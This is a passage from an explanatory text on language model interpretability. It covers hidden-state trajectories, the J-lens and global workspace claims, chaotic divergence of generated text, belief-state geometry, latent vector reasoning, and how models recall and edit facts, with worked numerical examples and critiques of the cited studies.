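| (0, 1, 0) | 1, −1, 0 | 0.43 | 0.2 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1, 1, 0 | 0.04 | 0.7 |
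| (1, 0, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | no limit |

The last movement raises all scores equally, so the probabilities stay the same. A state can therefore move much further along (1, 0, 1) than along (0, 1, 0) without affecting the prediction. The states with nearly the same prediction form a region around the original state, stretched in the directions that affect the prediction least. The regions at successive layers make up a tube around the trajectory.

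If the target is the actual next token, the normal path usually has some loss, and a small movement can raise or lower that loss in proportion to the movement's size. Mudarisov and colleagues prove that when the loss is low, K still accounts for most of the curvature of the loss-to-go, and the rest of the curvature is at most proportional to the square root of the loss.

They tested these predictions on open models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters by adding small vectors to hidden states and running the remaining layers. When the target was the model's own prediction, ½ vᵀKv predicted the changes well for random movements of moderate size. The effects of smaller movements were hard to distinguish from numerical noise. Along the most sensitive directions, the predictions were most accurate for the smallest movements and generally got worse as the movements grew. When the target was the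 actual next token, the slope alone predicted the change about as well as the slope and curvature together, while the curvature alone did much worse.

The researchers then compared movements of equal length along sensitive and insensitive directions. At almost every layer, movements along sensitive directions changed the prediction by orders of magnitude more, and the gap usually widened towards the end of the model. Some difference was to be expected, because they chose the directions by calculating how each state affects the output. The experiment shows the size of the difference, but not whether the sensitive directions correspond to concepts.

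To estimate how many directions matter, they calculated an effective rank from the eigenvalues of K, which give its sensitivity along a set of perpendicular directions:

effective rank = (sum of eigenvalues)² / sum of squared eigenvalues.

Three equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 3, while the eigenvalues 4, 1 and 0 give 25/17, or about 1.5. In the models tested, the effective rank rose gradually with depth, especially in the middle and later layers, but stayed far below the hidden state's number of dimensions. Intrinsic dimension can still fall in later layers while effective rank rises, because intrinsic dimension describes how the states of many texts differ, while effective rank measures how many directions matter for a prediction.

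A direction that doesn't matter for one prediction may still matter for a later one, because later tokens can attend to the same state. K measures sensitivity only at one target position, and only close to the normal path.

### Which part of the state the model can put into words

At each layer, the J-lens assigns every token in the vocabulary a vector, the direction that on average makes the model more likely to produce that token next or later. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all sums of a few such vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model they tested, the J-space part of the hidden states never explained more than 10 percent of their variance beyond what random directions explained.

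In that model, meaningful readings appeared about 38 percent of the way through the layers. From about 92 percent onward, the lens mostly showed the next token. In one test, Claude had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readings moved from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then "seven". In the final layers they changed to "edly", the rest of the word it was copying.

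To test whether the model uses these vectors, the researchers swapped one concept for another. Suppose a state is (3, 0, 5), with the first coordinate for "spider" and the second for "ant". Swapping the two gives (0, 3, 5) and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this kind of swap changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, it produced the intended answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

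Exchanging the animal vectors took effect earlier than exchanging the answer vectors, by about 17 percent of the model's depth. If the "spider" vector already contained some of the vector for "8", both exchanges should have worked at the same depth.

The researchers also computed directions for such unstated steps without the J-lens and split each one into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part explained about 10 to 15 percent of the variance of these directions, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder worked in 28 percent of trials, and in 6 percent when they held the J-space part at its original value. Most of the remainder's effect therefore passed through the J-space in later layers.

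But a model can use information without this part of the state. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude processed questions about a Spanish passage, it said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The same was true of the character counts that Claude uses to break lines. When Claude only had to continue a passage, no counts appeared on the lens, and replacing them did not move the line break. But when asked how long a line was, Claude answered 46 without the replacement and 65 with it.

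Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position had little effect on Claude's ability to answer multiple-choice questions or find answers in a passage. It impaired multi-step reasoning, translation and sonnet writing much more. It affected arithmetic word problems less when Claude wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, perhaps because writing the steps left fewer intermediate results to hold in its hidden states.

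The lens covers only concepts that have a one-token name, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also lists concepts without showing how they relate, so you can't tell from the readings "spider", "legs" and "eight" what has eight legs. The lack of meaningful readings in the first third of the layers may be a limitation of the lens rather than a fact about the model.

### The comparison with a global workspace

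According to global workspace theory, a theory of conscious access in the brain, many specialized processes run in parallel outside awareness. In this account, information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which then broadcasts it to many other processes.

Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space has several of these functions. To test broadcasting, they replaced "France" with "China" in the hidden states for prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and Claude gave the answers for China in each case. Of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and number words, 76 produced the intended answer, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the vectors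 for number words may not match its own representation of them.

They also looked for a counterpart to "ignition", which in the neuronal version of the theory is the sudden change that brings one interpretation into the workspace. They added a mixture of two countries' embeddings after the last word of sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the state changed smoothly as they varied the mixture. From about 38 percent of the way through the layers, it stayed near one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This measurement did not use the J-lens, so it is separate evidence that something changes at that depth.

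But the researchers do not claim that Claude has the architecture the theory describes. They found no clearly separate specialized processors, and a transformer has no loops that return information to earlier layers while it processes a token. They also say it is unclear whether the abrupt switch resembles ignition in the brain. Their claims are about what information the model can report and use, and they take no position on whether it has subjective experience.

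Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a response from Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they explain that they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers before publication, and that the study changed partly in response. They therefore had some influence on the work they were assessing, although they are outside Anthropic.

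## In what sense is a whole answer a trajectory?

A layer trajectory ends with the choice of a single token, but an answer may contain thousands of tokens. A token trajectory is the series of hidden states at one layer, one for each token of the text. Researchers often describe a whole answer, or a chain of written reasoning, as a token trajectory. Each new token in it starts from a fresh vector, whereas each layer in a layer trajectory adds to the previous state.

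### The loop that produces an answer

To write an answer, the program repeatedly chooses a token from the model's probabilities and runs the model again. It keeps the chosen token and discards the probabilities. The token's embedding becomes the first hidden state at a new position, where attention reads the keys and values the model has stored for all earlier positions.

Suppose the prompt is "For dinner we had", and the model gives "pasta" a probability of 0.55 and "guests" 0.45. If the program draws "pasta", the answer might become "pasta with tomato sauce". If it draws "guests", the answer might become "guests from Norway". As with "bank" before "river", the hidden states for the four prompt words are the same in both runs, so only the later positions can represent whether "had" refers to eating or hosting.

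Suppose the embedding of "pasta" is (2, 0) and that of "guests" is (0, 2). Although the two tokens have almost equal probabilities, the next input is one of these two vectors, never a point between them. The path therefore branches each time a token is drawn. Always picking the most probable token removes the randomness, but the path still jumps from one embedding to the next.

### What the last vector leaves out

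In physics, the state of a system includes everything that determines its future. For a thrown ball, this means its velocity as well as its position. A language model's last hidden state does not include everything that determines the text that follows. For example, the next word might be "asleep" after both "The cat is called Tom. It is" and "The cat is called Max. It is", so the final states at "is" could be nearly the same. If the cat's name is needed later, the model can still retrieve it from the earlier position through attention.

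Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, therefore treat all the hidden states in the context window as the state of the system. Each hidden state in the model they studied has 1,536 dimensions, and they used a window of 3,096 tokens, so the system's state at each layer consists of about 4.8 million numbers. They compare the model to a delay system, whose next step depends on a stretch of its past. Distances between single hidden states were noisy and reflected differences in meaning poorly, so they compared windows of 16 states instead.

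A plot of the last vectors therefore shows only part of the process. Two paths in the plot can meet at a point and then separate, even if the model always picks the most probable token. If each point were the full state, paths that met would stay together, because the same state would always lead to the same continuation.

### Straight paths and zigzags

If a path were perfectly straight with equal steps, one could predict the next state by repeating the last step. In 2023, Hosseini and Fedorenko tested whether language models straighten the paths of sentences. At each layer, they measured the average angle between consecutive steps from word to word. The angle fell from the first layers to the middle ones in trained models, but not in untrained ones. Models that were better at predicting the next word straightened the paths more, and sentences with straighter paths were easier for the models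 to predict. These are correlations, so they do not establish that straightening causes better predictions.

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) reports that paths zigzag at the last layer. Anderson recorded more than 25,000 chains of reasoning about law, science, code and mathematics from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The average cosine between consecutive steps was about −0.4 in every domain and at both sizes, which corresponds to a turn of about 114 degrees. He calls this a universal oscillation and suggests that it comes from attention and MLPs pulling in opposite directions.

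A simpler explanation is that consecutive states at the last layer are nearly unrelated. Suppose a, b and c are independent random points from the same cloud, and s² is their average squared distance from its centre. The steps are b − a and c − b. Because b appears in both with opposite signs, their dot product averages −s², while the squared length of each step averages 2s². In many dimensions, the cosine is therefore close to −s²/2s² = −0.5. The measured −0.4 is close to this. Attention and MLPs also alternate within a layer, whereas Anderson's steps go from one token to the next. His result does not contradict Hosseini and Fedorenko's, because they found the straightening between the first and middle layers and did not claim that the paths became straight.

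Anderson's main claim is that larger models reorganize some kinds of reasoning. In law, the number of dimensions that account for 95 percent of the variance fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one, a change he calls "crystallization". The number stayed at 501 in mathematics and barely changed in science, from 237 to 235. But he computed these figures from the last state of each prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so they describe how the questions differ rather than the shape of the paths.

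For the paths, he reports the ratio of this number to the typical number of dimensions within a single path. In law, the ratio fell from 9.82 in the smaller model to 0.98 in the larger one. Dividing 501 by 9.82 and 274 by 0.98 gives about 51 and 280 dimensions per path, respectively, so individual paths seem to spread over more dimensions in the larger model. The figure is also 51 for mathematics in both models and for science in the smaller one, so it may reflect a limit in the calculation.

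In law, the overall direction from the first state to the last did become more uniform. Its average cosine with the mean direction rose from 0.72 to 0.94. Anderson's 512-token limit on answers could explain this. If the larger model finished more of its answers within that limit, more of its paths would end on the same closing token.

He also trained a network to predict the last state of a path from its first state and first step. A second trained network identified the answer from the predicted state in 63.6 percent of held-out legal tasks, about ten percentage points above the baselines. The start of a path thus contains some information about the answer, but the model may still need the steps in between to reach it reliably.

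### Reasoning as drift and noise

A path traced token by token is jerky, partly because many tokens serve only grammar. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, recorded the last-layer state only at the end of each sentence. Their data cover eight models and about 40,000 steps from one sentence to the next. They left out very small steps, which they regarded as jitter.

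A single linear rule that predicts each state from the previous one had an R² of 0.51. The errors formed several clusters, which suggested that the model moves differently in different phases of an answer. Carson and Reisizadeh therefore fitted a model with four regimes:

next state = current state + drift in the current regime + noise.

The drift is a linear function of the current state within a 40-dimensional subspace. Each regime has its own function and noise level, and a fixed probability of switching to each of the others. Using separate regimes can help. For example, if a state moves by +2 in one regime and by −2 in another, and both are equally common, a single average rule predicts no movement and is wrong every time. With four regimes, the R² on new paths rose to 0.68.

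The improvement was measured, but the names for the regimes are an interpretation. Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that the regimes correspond to phases such as breaking down a problem, exploring, and getting stuck in a loop. The clusters came from the errors of the linear rule, not from labelled examples of these activities. The noise stands for everything the simpler model leaves out, as in the random process that Sarfati and colleagues fitted to layer trajectories. It does not mean that the language model behaves randomly between two sentences. The 40 dimensions account for only about half of the variance, and the fitted model predicts states, not whether the final answer is right.

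### How nearby paths separate

In a chaotic system, a tiny difference between two starting points grows exponentially:

distance at time t ≈ initial distance × exp(λt), with λ greater than 0.

Jaca and colleagues looked for this behaviour in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They added tiny random vectors to the embeddings of a prompt and let the model continue from there. The model always chose the most probable token, so any difference between two runs came from the starting point and not from random sampling.

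In about 90 percent of pairs, both runs at first produced the same tokens, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the paths quickly moved far apart. This can happen when two tokens have nearly equal scores. If the scores are 2.001 and 2.000, raising the lower one by 0.002 reverses the choice, and every later state depends on which token was chosen.

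To find out what carries the small difference forward, Jaca and colleagues limited how many recent tokens attention could reach:

| Reach of attention | What happened to the two runs |
|---|---|
| The current token only | They never separated, because no information passed between positions |
| A few tokens | They separated almost at once |
| An intermediate number | They never separated |
| A large number | They separated after a delay |

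The third row is the most informative. With an intermediate reach, the altered prompt has little effect on the first few choices, so both runs produce the same tokens. Once these tokens fill the window, the prompt is out of reach and the runs no longer differ. With a longer reach, the model can still attend to the stored states of the altered prompt, which preserves the small difference until it eventually changes a token.

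The experiment shows that the path is sensitive to its starting point, but "chaos" describes this only loosely. Exponential curves fitted the distances poorly, and the researchers say that the discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of λ. They suggest counting the tokens before the first difference instead. They tested divergence in only one small model. The sensitivity still matters in practice because rounding errors on a graphics processor are also tiny changes, and Jaca and colleagues note that earlier work found such errors can lead to different outputs.

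They conclude that the model does not encode the distant future of its text but arrives at it while generating. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that a small disturbance can change that future. This could happen even if the model had a plan, just as a person who plans a route may end up elsewhere after one wrong turn. To find out whether a state contains a plan, researchers have to look for one there and see what happens when they change it.

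### A rhyme chosen before the line

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". To see which concepts were active at each token, the researchers used a learned dictionary of directions, similar to that of a sparse autoencoder. The directions for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, although a model could in principle write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

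The researchers then changed the hidden states at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they replaced "rabbit" with "green", the line ended in "green", which does not rhyme. Claude also changed the words before the ending to lead up to it. The state at the line break therefore influenced the last word, several tokens later, and the words in between.

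This is stronger evidence for planning than a successful probe would be, because changing the candidate word changed the line. It also fits the sensitivity that Jaca and colleagues found. The plan covered a single line and included more than one candidate word, and a different word at the line break was enough to replace it. The experiment does not show that a model holds an entire long answer in its state when it starts to write.

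### Beliefs that move with each token

The clearest case of a meaningful token trajectory comes from small models trained on artificial text. Researchers generate the text with a random process that has hidden states. They know the rules of the process, but the language model only receives the tokens. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each hidden state, given the text so far. This set of probabilities is called a belief state.

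For example, imagine a machine that is in state A or state B. In state A it prints "a" with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise "b". In state B it prints "a" with a probability of 0.2. After each letter, it stays in the same state with a probability of 0.9. Before any letter, both states are equally likely. If the first letter is "a", the probabilities change in three steps:

1. Multiply each by the chance of printing "a". This gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for B.
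2. Allow for a switch. This gives 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.37 for A and 0.13 for B.
3. Divide by the sum, 0.5, so that the probabilities add up to one. This gives 0.74 and 0.26.

| Text so far | Probability of state A | Probability that the next letter is "a" |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| a | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| aa | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| aab | 0.55 | 0.53 |

In general, if η is the row of probabilities before a token x, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a matrix that combines the chance of printing x with the chances of switching, the new belief is

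η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾).

With two hidden states, every belief is a point on a line segment, and each letter moves the point. With three, the beliefs lie in a triangle and can form fractal patterns. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) cite their 2024 finding of this geometry in the activations of trained transformers. The trajectory has an exact meaning here, because theory specifies where the point should be after any text. Two texts that lead to the same belief also give the same probabilities for what comes next, however different they look.

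The formula computes each belief from only the last belief and the new token, but the transformer computes each state from the new token's embedding and what attention collects from earlier positions. The path of beliefs therefore describes the model's result at each token without showing how the model computed it.

### Separate beliefs about separate causes

Real text has many hidden causes at once, such as the topic, the tone and the speaker. If five causes have three possible states each, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Assigning a probability to every combination takes 242 numbers, since the probabilities have to add up to one. Keeping separate probabilities for each cause takes only 5 × 2 = 10 numbers.

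Separate beliefs about two causes can lose information about how the causes are related. Suppose each cause has two values, each with a probability of 0.5. If the causes are independent, all four combinations have a probability of 0.25. If they usually agree, the two matching combinations might each have a probability of 0.4 and the other two 0.1. The separate beliefs are the same in both cases, and only the joint belief differs.

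Shai and colleagues tested whether a transformer learns one joint belief about several processes or a separate belief about each. They ran five random processes in parallel, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, and merged their outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens. Nothing in the tokens showed that there were five processes. They trained a small GPT-2-style transformer on short sequences of these tokens. Capturing 95 percent of the variance in its hidden states should take 135 dimensions if it learned joint beliefs and 10 if it learned separate ones. During training, the number fell to about 10, and a linear map could recover the belief about each process from the hidden states.

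The main model had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint version, but models with 480 dimensions gave similar results. When the processes did not separate cleanly, the models still learned separate beliefs first and added dimensions later, even though this made their early predictions worse.

This could explain why concepts in language models might have their own nearly perpendicular subspaces. But the evidence comes from processes whose hidden causes the researchers built in. Nobody has a list of the hidden causes of ordinary text, so researchers can't check a large model's beliefs against one. The nearest comparison is the curved sheet that Sarfati and colleagues found in Llama, which did not split neatly into one part for the mean and one for the spread.

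### Reasoning steps without words

In the experiments so far, each step of the path had to pass through a token. Some researchers remove this restriction by feeding vectors back into the model instead. The simplest replacement is an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. After "For dinner we had", the next input would be 0.55 × (2, 0) + 0.45 × (0, 2) = (1.1, 0.9), which keeps both continuations open. In 2024, Hao and colleagues fed the model's hidden state back as the next input.

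Kumar, Kaloga and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs*, use a third method:

next input = previous input + predicted step.

A small added layer predicts each vector step from the current hidden state. In training, it learns to match the differences between the embeddings of consecutive tokens in written solutions, with less weight on later steps. When the model solves a new problem, it takes a fixed number of these steps before continuing in words.

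The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on 10,000 written solutions to mathematical problems, and compared them with the same models trained to reason only in words. On 500 competition problems, the larger model's correct answers had a median length of about 2,000 tokens when it used only words, and about 350 steps, including the vectors, when it began with 10 or 20 vector steps. With a limit of 512 steps, the version with ten vector steps solved more than 40 percent of the problems. The version that used only words solved almost none, because it usually ran out of steps before answering.

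With a limit of 4,096 steps, reasoning in words caught up with reasoning in vectors and was often more accurate. Accuracy also fell when the model took 80 or 100 vector steps in a row, perhaps because small errors built up without tokens to correct them. Choosing a token discards information, but it returns the path to a vector the model was trained on.

The vector steps themselves helped shorten the answers, beyond the effect of training. On simpler arithmetic problems, the trained model needed a median of about 1,000 tokens for a correct answer with the vector steps switched off, and fewer than 200 steps when it used five or ten vector steps. Kumar and colleagues also compared the hidden states during the vector steps with those during a written solution. In correct answers, the hidden state at the last vector step most closely matched one that was, on average, 81 to 91 percent of the way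 through the written solution, depending on the problem set.

The input vectors were almost perpendicular to the embeddings of the matching words. This does not fit well with the method's premise that useful vectors would lie close to the path of the words. A reasoning step therefore does not have to correspond to any word. But in a typical correct answer to a competition problem, the model still generated more than 300 tokens after its vector steps, so the experiment does not show that it could do without words altogether.

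### Measurements and metaphors

An answer is literally a trajectory in the sense that the model produces a series of points. We can measure the angle between two steps, or the number of tokens before two runs differ, but such numbers need a baseline, as Anderson's cosine of −0.4 shows. For the path of beliefs in an artificial process, theory also predicts the shape in advance. Words such as "flow", "landscape" and "attractor" imply something further, that something in the space pulls the state along.

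Zhang, Dong and Li (2025), in *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models*, picture the state moving downhill on a surface towards stable valleys while the context also pushes it. They acknowledge that this surface cannot be derived from the model's parameters, so they measure three properties of the path instead. One is the average distance between consecutive last-layer states. In 1,080 runs with six models, shorter distances were associated with more predictable text, even after the researchers controlled for the model and the sampling settings. They also found that the states form clusters, which they interpret as valleys.

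The link between step length and predictability has been measured, but the valleys are still a metaphor. Clusters depend only on where the states lie, not on the order in which they occur. To show that a cluster attracts the state, one would have to push the state out and see whether it returns.

Lee-Jenkins (2025), in *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction*, applies the word to something else again. His trajectory is a path of the probabilities for a single next token, in an imaginary time during which the text does not change. If sᵢ is the score of token i and the sampling temperature is 1, its probability pᵢ changes at the rate

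pᵢ × (sᵢ − average score),

where the average weights each score by its current probability. Lee-Jenkins claims that this path converges to the softmax probabilities, but the equation does not have that property. With the scores 3, 1 and 0 for "Paris", "Rome" and "seven" and equal probabilities at the start, the path reaches the softmax values of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 at time 1. By time 2, "Paris" is at 0.98, and it continues towards 1. An extra term for the entropy of the probabilities would make the path stop at the softmax values. But even the corrected path would not describe anything that happens inside a model, and Lee-Jenkins does not claim that it does. The program calculates the softmax directly from the scores.

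## How does a model recall a fact?

Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a language model will usually predict "Seattle". The prompt doesn't contain the answer, so it must come from the model's parameters. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how this happens in GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. Every prompt named a subject, such as the Space Needle, and a relation, such as being in a city.

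Their account has three steps:

1. In the early layers, MLPs add many attributes of the subject to the hidden state at the last token of its name. For the Space Needle, these might include Seattle, towers and tourism.
2. Attention carries information about the relation, "is in the city of", to the last position in the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the last position extract the attribute that fits the relation from the subject's state.

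The attributes collect at the last token of the name because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. At "Space", the model has no information about the "Needle" that follows.

### Evidence for the three steps

Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to the subject's state and listed the 50 highest-scoring tokens to see what the state contains. For "Iron Man", the tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". They then measured what share of the 50 tokens were uncommon words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose to nearly 50 percent in the later layers at the last token of the name. For the average embedding of the name's tokens, it was 4 percent in GPT-2 and about 12 percent in GPT-J.

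Most of the increase came from the MLPs. When the researchers set the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs to zero at this position, the share at layer 40 of GPT-2 fell by about 88 percent. Doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30 percent.

They also blocked the last position from attending to certain words across several neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35 to 45 percent. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation before information about the subject.

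Finally, they applied the unembedding to the vectors that attention adds at the last position. For 68 percent of prompts in GPT-2, the highest-scoring token in at least one layer was the model's final answer, compared with 31 percent for the vectors that the MLPs add. The figure for attention fell to about 30 percent when they blocked the last position from attending to the subject. The extracted answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so the attention heads do more than copy the most prominent attribute.

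But in about a third of the prompts, attention did not extract the answer in this sense. The unembedding also gives only a rough picture of early states, and a word from a Wikipedia passage is not always an attribute of the subject.

A newer study, *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026), provides evidence for the step that carries information about the relation. Popovič and Färber trained linear probes on the outputs of attention heads in three Llama 3 models and Qwen3 4B, taken just before the model wrote the second of two names in a sentence. The probes identified which of five relations the sentence expressed with about 90 percent accuracy. Accuracy was about 65 percent when the researchers kept only the part of the outputs that came from the last token of the first name. Other parts of the text therefore supplied much of the information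 about the relation, although a successful probe does not show that the model uses that information.

### MLPs as key-value memories

In 2021, Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed that MLPs work as key-value memories. We can write the output of an MLP as a sum over its neurons:

MLP(h) = σ(k₁ · h) v₁ + σ(k₂ · h) v₂ + … + σ(kₙ · h) vₙ.

Here kᵢ is the input vector of neuron i, vᵢ is its output vector, and σ is the nonlinear function. In this interpretation, the input vector is a "key", a pattern the neuron responds to, and the output vector is a "value" that makes certain tokens more likely.

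For example, let the first coordinate of a state represent "Space" and the second "Needle". Neuron A responds to the whole name, with a strength of ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), and its value points towards "Seattle" and "tower". Neuron B responds to needles in general, with a strength of ReLU(h₂), and its value points towards "thread". The numbers are invented:

| Text | State | Strength of A | Strength of B |
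|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| needle | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Space Needle, misspelt | (1, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An MLP resembles a dictionary in that the key determines what is retrieved. But a dictionary returns one entry for an exact match and otherwise nothing, whereas an MLP compares the state with all its keys at once and returns a weighted mixture of their values. In the example, the misspelt name still retrieves 60 percent of the vector for "Seattle", and the correct name also retrieves "thread". Neuron A's value has no separate field for the relation, so it returns "Seattle" and "tower" together, and a later step has to choose between them. In a real model, one neuron can respond to several unrelated patterns, and one fact can depend on many neurons.

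### Tracing a fact by damaging and restoring it

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests which hidden states matter for recalling a fact. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, explain the procedure, which takes three runs of the model:

1. The clean run uses the normal prompt, and the researcher saves the hidden states.
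2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the subject's embeddings, which usually makes the correct answer much less likely.
3. The restored run adds the same noise but replaces one state with its saved version.

The effect of that state is

indirect effect = probability of the answer in the restored run − probability in the corrupted run.

If restoring the state at "Needle" in one layer raises the probability of "Seattle" from 0.05 in the corrupted run to 0.45, the indirect effect is 0.40. Researchers can also restore only the output of an MLP or of attention. Meng and colleagues used this method to locate facts in the middle-layer MLPs of GPT models, at the last token of the subject.

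Choe and colleagues applied the method to 17 models, with 100 facts for each. In most GPT and Llama models, the early MLPs mattered most. In Qwen2.5 models and in DeepSeek models derived from them, restoring the output of early attention layers also had a large effect.

In another test, on Qwen2.5 1.5B, the researchers restored the subject's state but kept the output of one attention layer corrupted, choosing the layer where the effects were most concentrated. This lowered the indirect effect by only 8 percent, compared with 84 percent when they did the same with an MLP. But early attention did matter when they set the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero. They suggest that information can flow around a single blocked attention layer.

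Llama 3.2 3B also depended on early attention in the last test, so the contrast between model families is not consistent. A large effect also does not prove that attention stores the fact. Early attention has to combine the pieces of a name, so damaging it could prevent recall even if the MLPs store all the attributes.

### Why the best place to edit may be elsewhere

Meng and colleagues also used their results to edit facts, changing the weights of an MLP at the traced location so that the model gave a new answer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) shows that the most effective places to edit often differ from the traced ones. The paper rejects the inference, common among researchers, that a successful edit confirms where a fact is stored. An edit can succeed at the traced location even if that location is neither necessary for the change nor the best place to make it, and even if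 edits don't work better where the traced effect is stronger.

Editing one layer can change a fact that another layer supplies, because each layer adds to a running sum. Suppose the model answers "Seattle" when the sum is (3, 0) and "Paris" when it is (0, 3), and that layer 5 adds (3, 0). If we edit layer 8 to add (−3, 3), the sum becomes (0, 3) and the model answers "Paris", even though layer 5 still adds (3, 0) and layer 8 had nothing to do with the original answer.

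In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) offer a related explanation. They studied 2,000 facts in each of two newer models, using prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". First they looked for the earliest layer after which they could freeze the states of "Angela Merkel" without changing the answer, "German". Then they tried to skip earlier layers by passing Merkel's state around them and giving those layers the states from a prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". The layers they could not skip form a path.

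| Measurement | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average layer after which freezing works | 4.6 of 32 | 8.0 of 36 |
| Average path length, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Facts whose path skips at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
| Facts with a different path that also works | 80% | 83% |
| Average last layer of the different path | 13.9 | 18.1 |

These results confirm that the subject's state acquires the attribute early, but they are evidence against the idea that a single layer stores each fact. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works by changing a step the state has to pass through, even if the model stores the fact elsewhere.

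The last state on the path was often not enough by itself either. When the researchers kept only this state and replaced the earlier ones with those for Gates, Llama gave the wrong answer for 45 percent of facts and Qwen for 56 percent. Later positions must therefore use information from the subject's earlier states too, so the model does not always finish collecting attributes before it starts to pass them on. The researchers don't know whether the alternative paths are active when nobody intervenes.

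### Relations as linear maps

Extracting one attribute from the subject's state involves many layers and nonlinear functions. For some relations, however, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that a single linear map gives nearly the same result:

final state ≈ W × subject state + b.

The same W and b apply to every subject of a relation, so a map for "plays the instrument" that works for Miles Davis should also turn the state for the tuba player Carol Jantsch into one that predicts "tuba". Merullo and colleagues later used these maps to compare frequent and rare relations.

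Hernandez and colleagues calculate W from the model's rates of change, without training. Suppose the model computes F(s) = s² for a single number s. At s = 3, F(s) is 9 and its rate of change is 6, so nearby values are approximately 9 + 6(s − 3) = 6s − 9. This gives W = 6 and b = −9. At s = 3.1, the approximation is 9.6 and the true value is 9.61, but at s = 5, the approximation is 21 and the true value is 25. A linear map can therefore work for all subjects only if the model's computation is nearly linear across them.

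With vectors, the rate of change is the Jacobian of the final state with respect to the subject's state. The researchers average it over eight subjects to get W and average the remaining constants to get b. The resulting map underestimates how much the final state changes from one subject to another, so they multiply W by a fixed factor, which was 2.25 for GPT-J.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations in GPT-J and measured how often the map's top token matched the model's own prediction for new subjects. For almost half of the relations, the two matched more than 60 percent of the time. For companies and their chief executives, they matched less than 6 percent of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. Most of the worst failures were on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. The researchers suggest that these relations may have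 too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

The maps can also reveal facts that the model does not output. In one test, the prompt stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then asked for the capital. On such prompts, GPT-J's top prediction was the true answer only 2 percent of the time. When the researchers applied the relation's map to the last mention of the subject, the map's top token was the true answer 54 percent of the time.

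Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the main test on OLMo 3 7B. The map matched the model's prediction for 87.5 percent of countries' capitals but only 7.5 percent of people's fathers. To find out why, they measured how readily the subject's state evoked the answer when the prompt named no relation, using "{} is known for" with the subject's name in the gap. Across 28 relations, this measure correlated with the maps' success at 0.74. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69.

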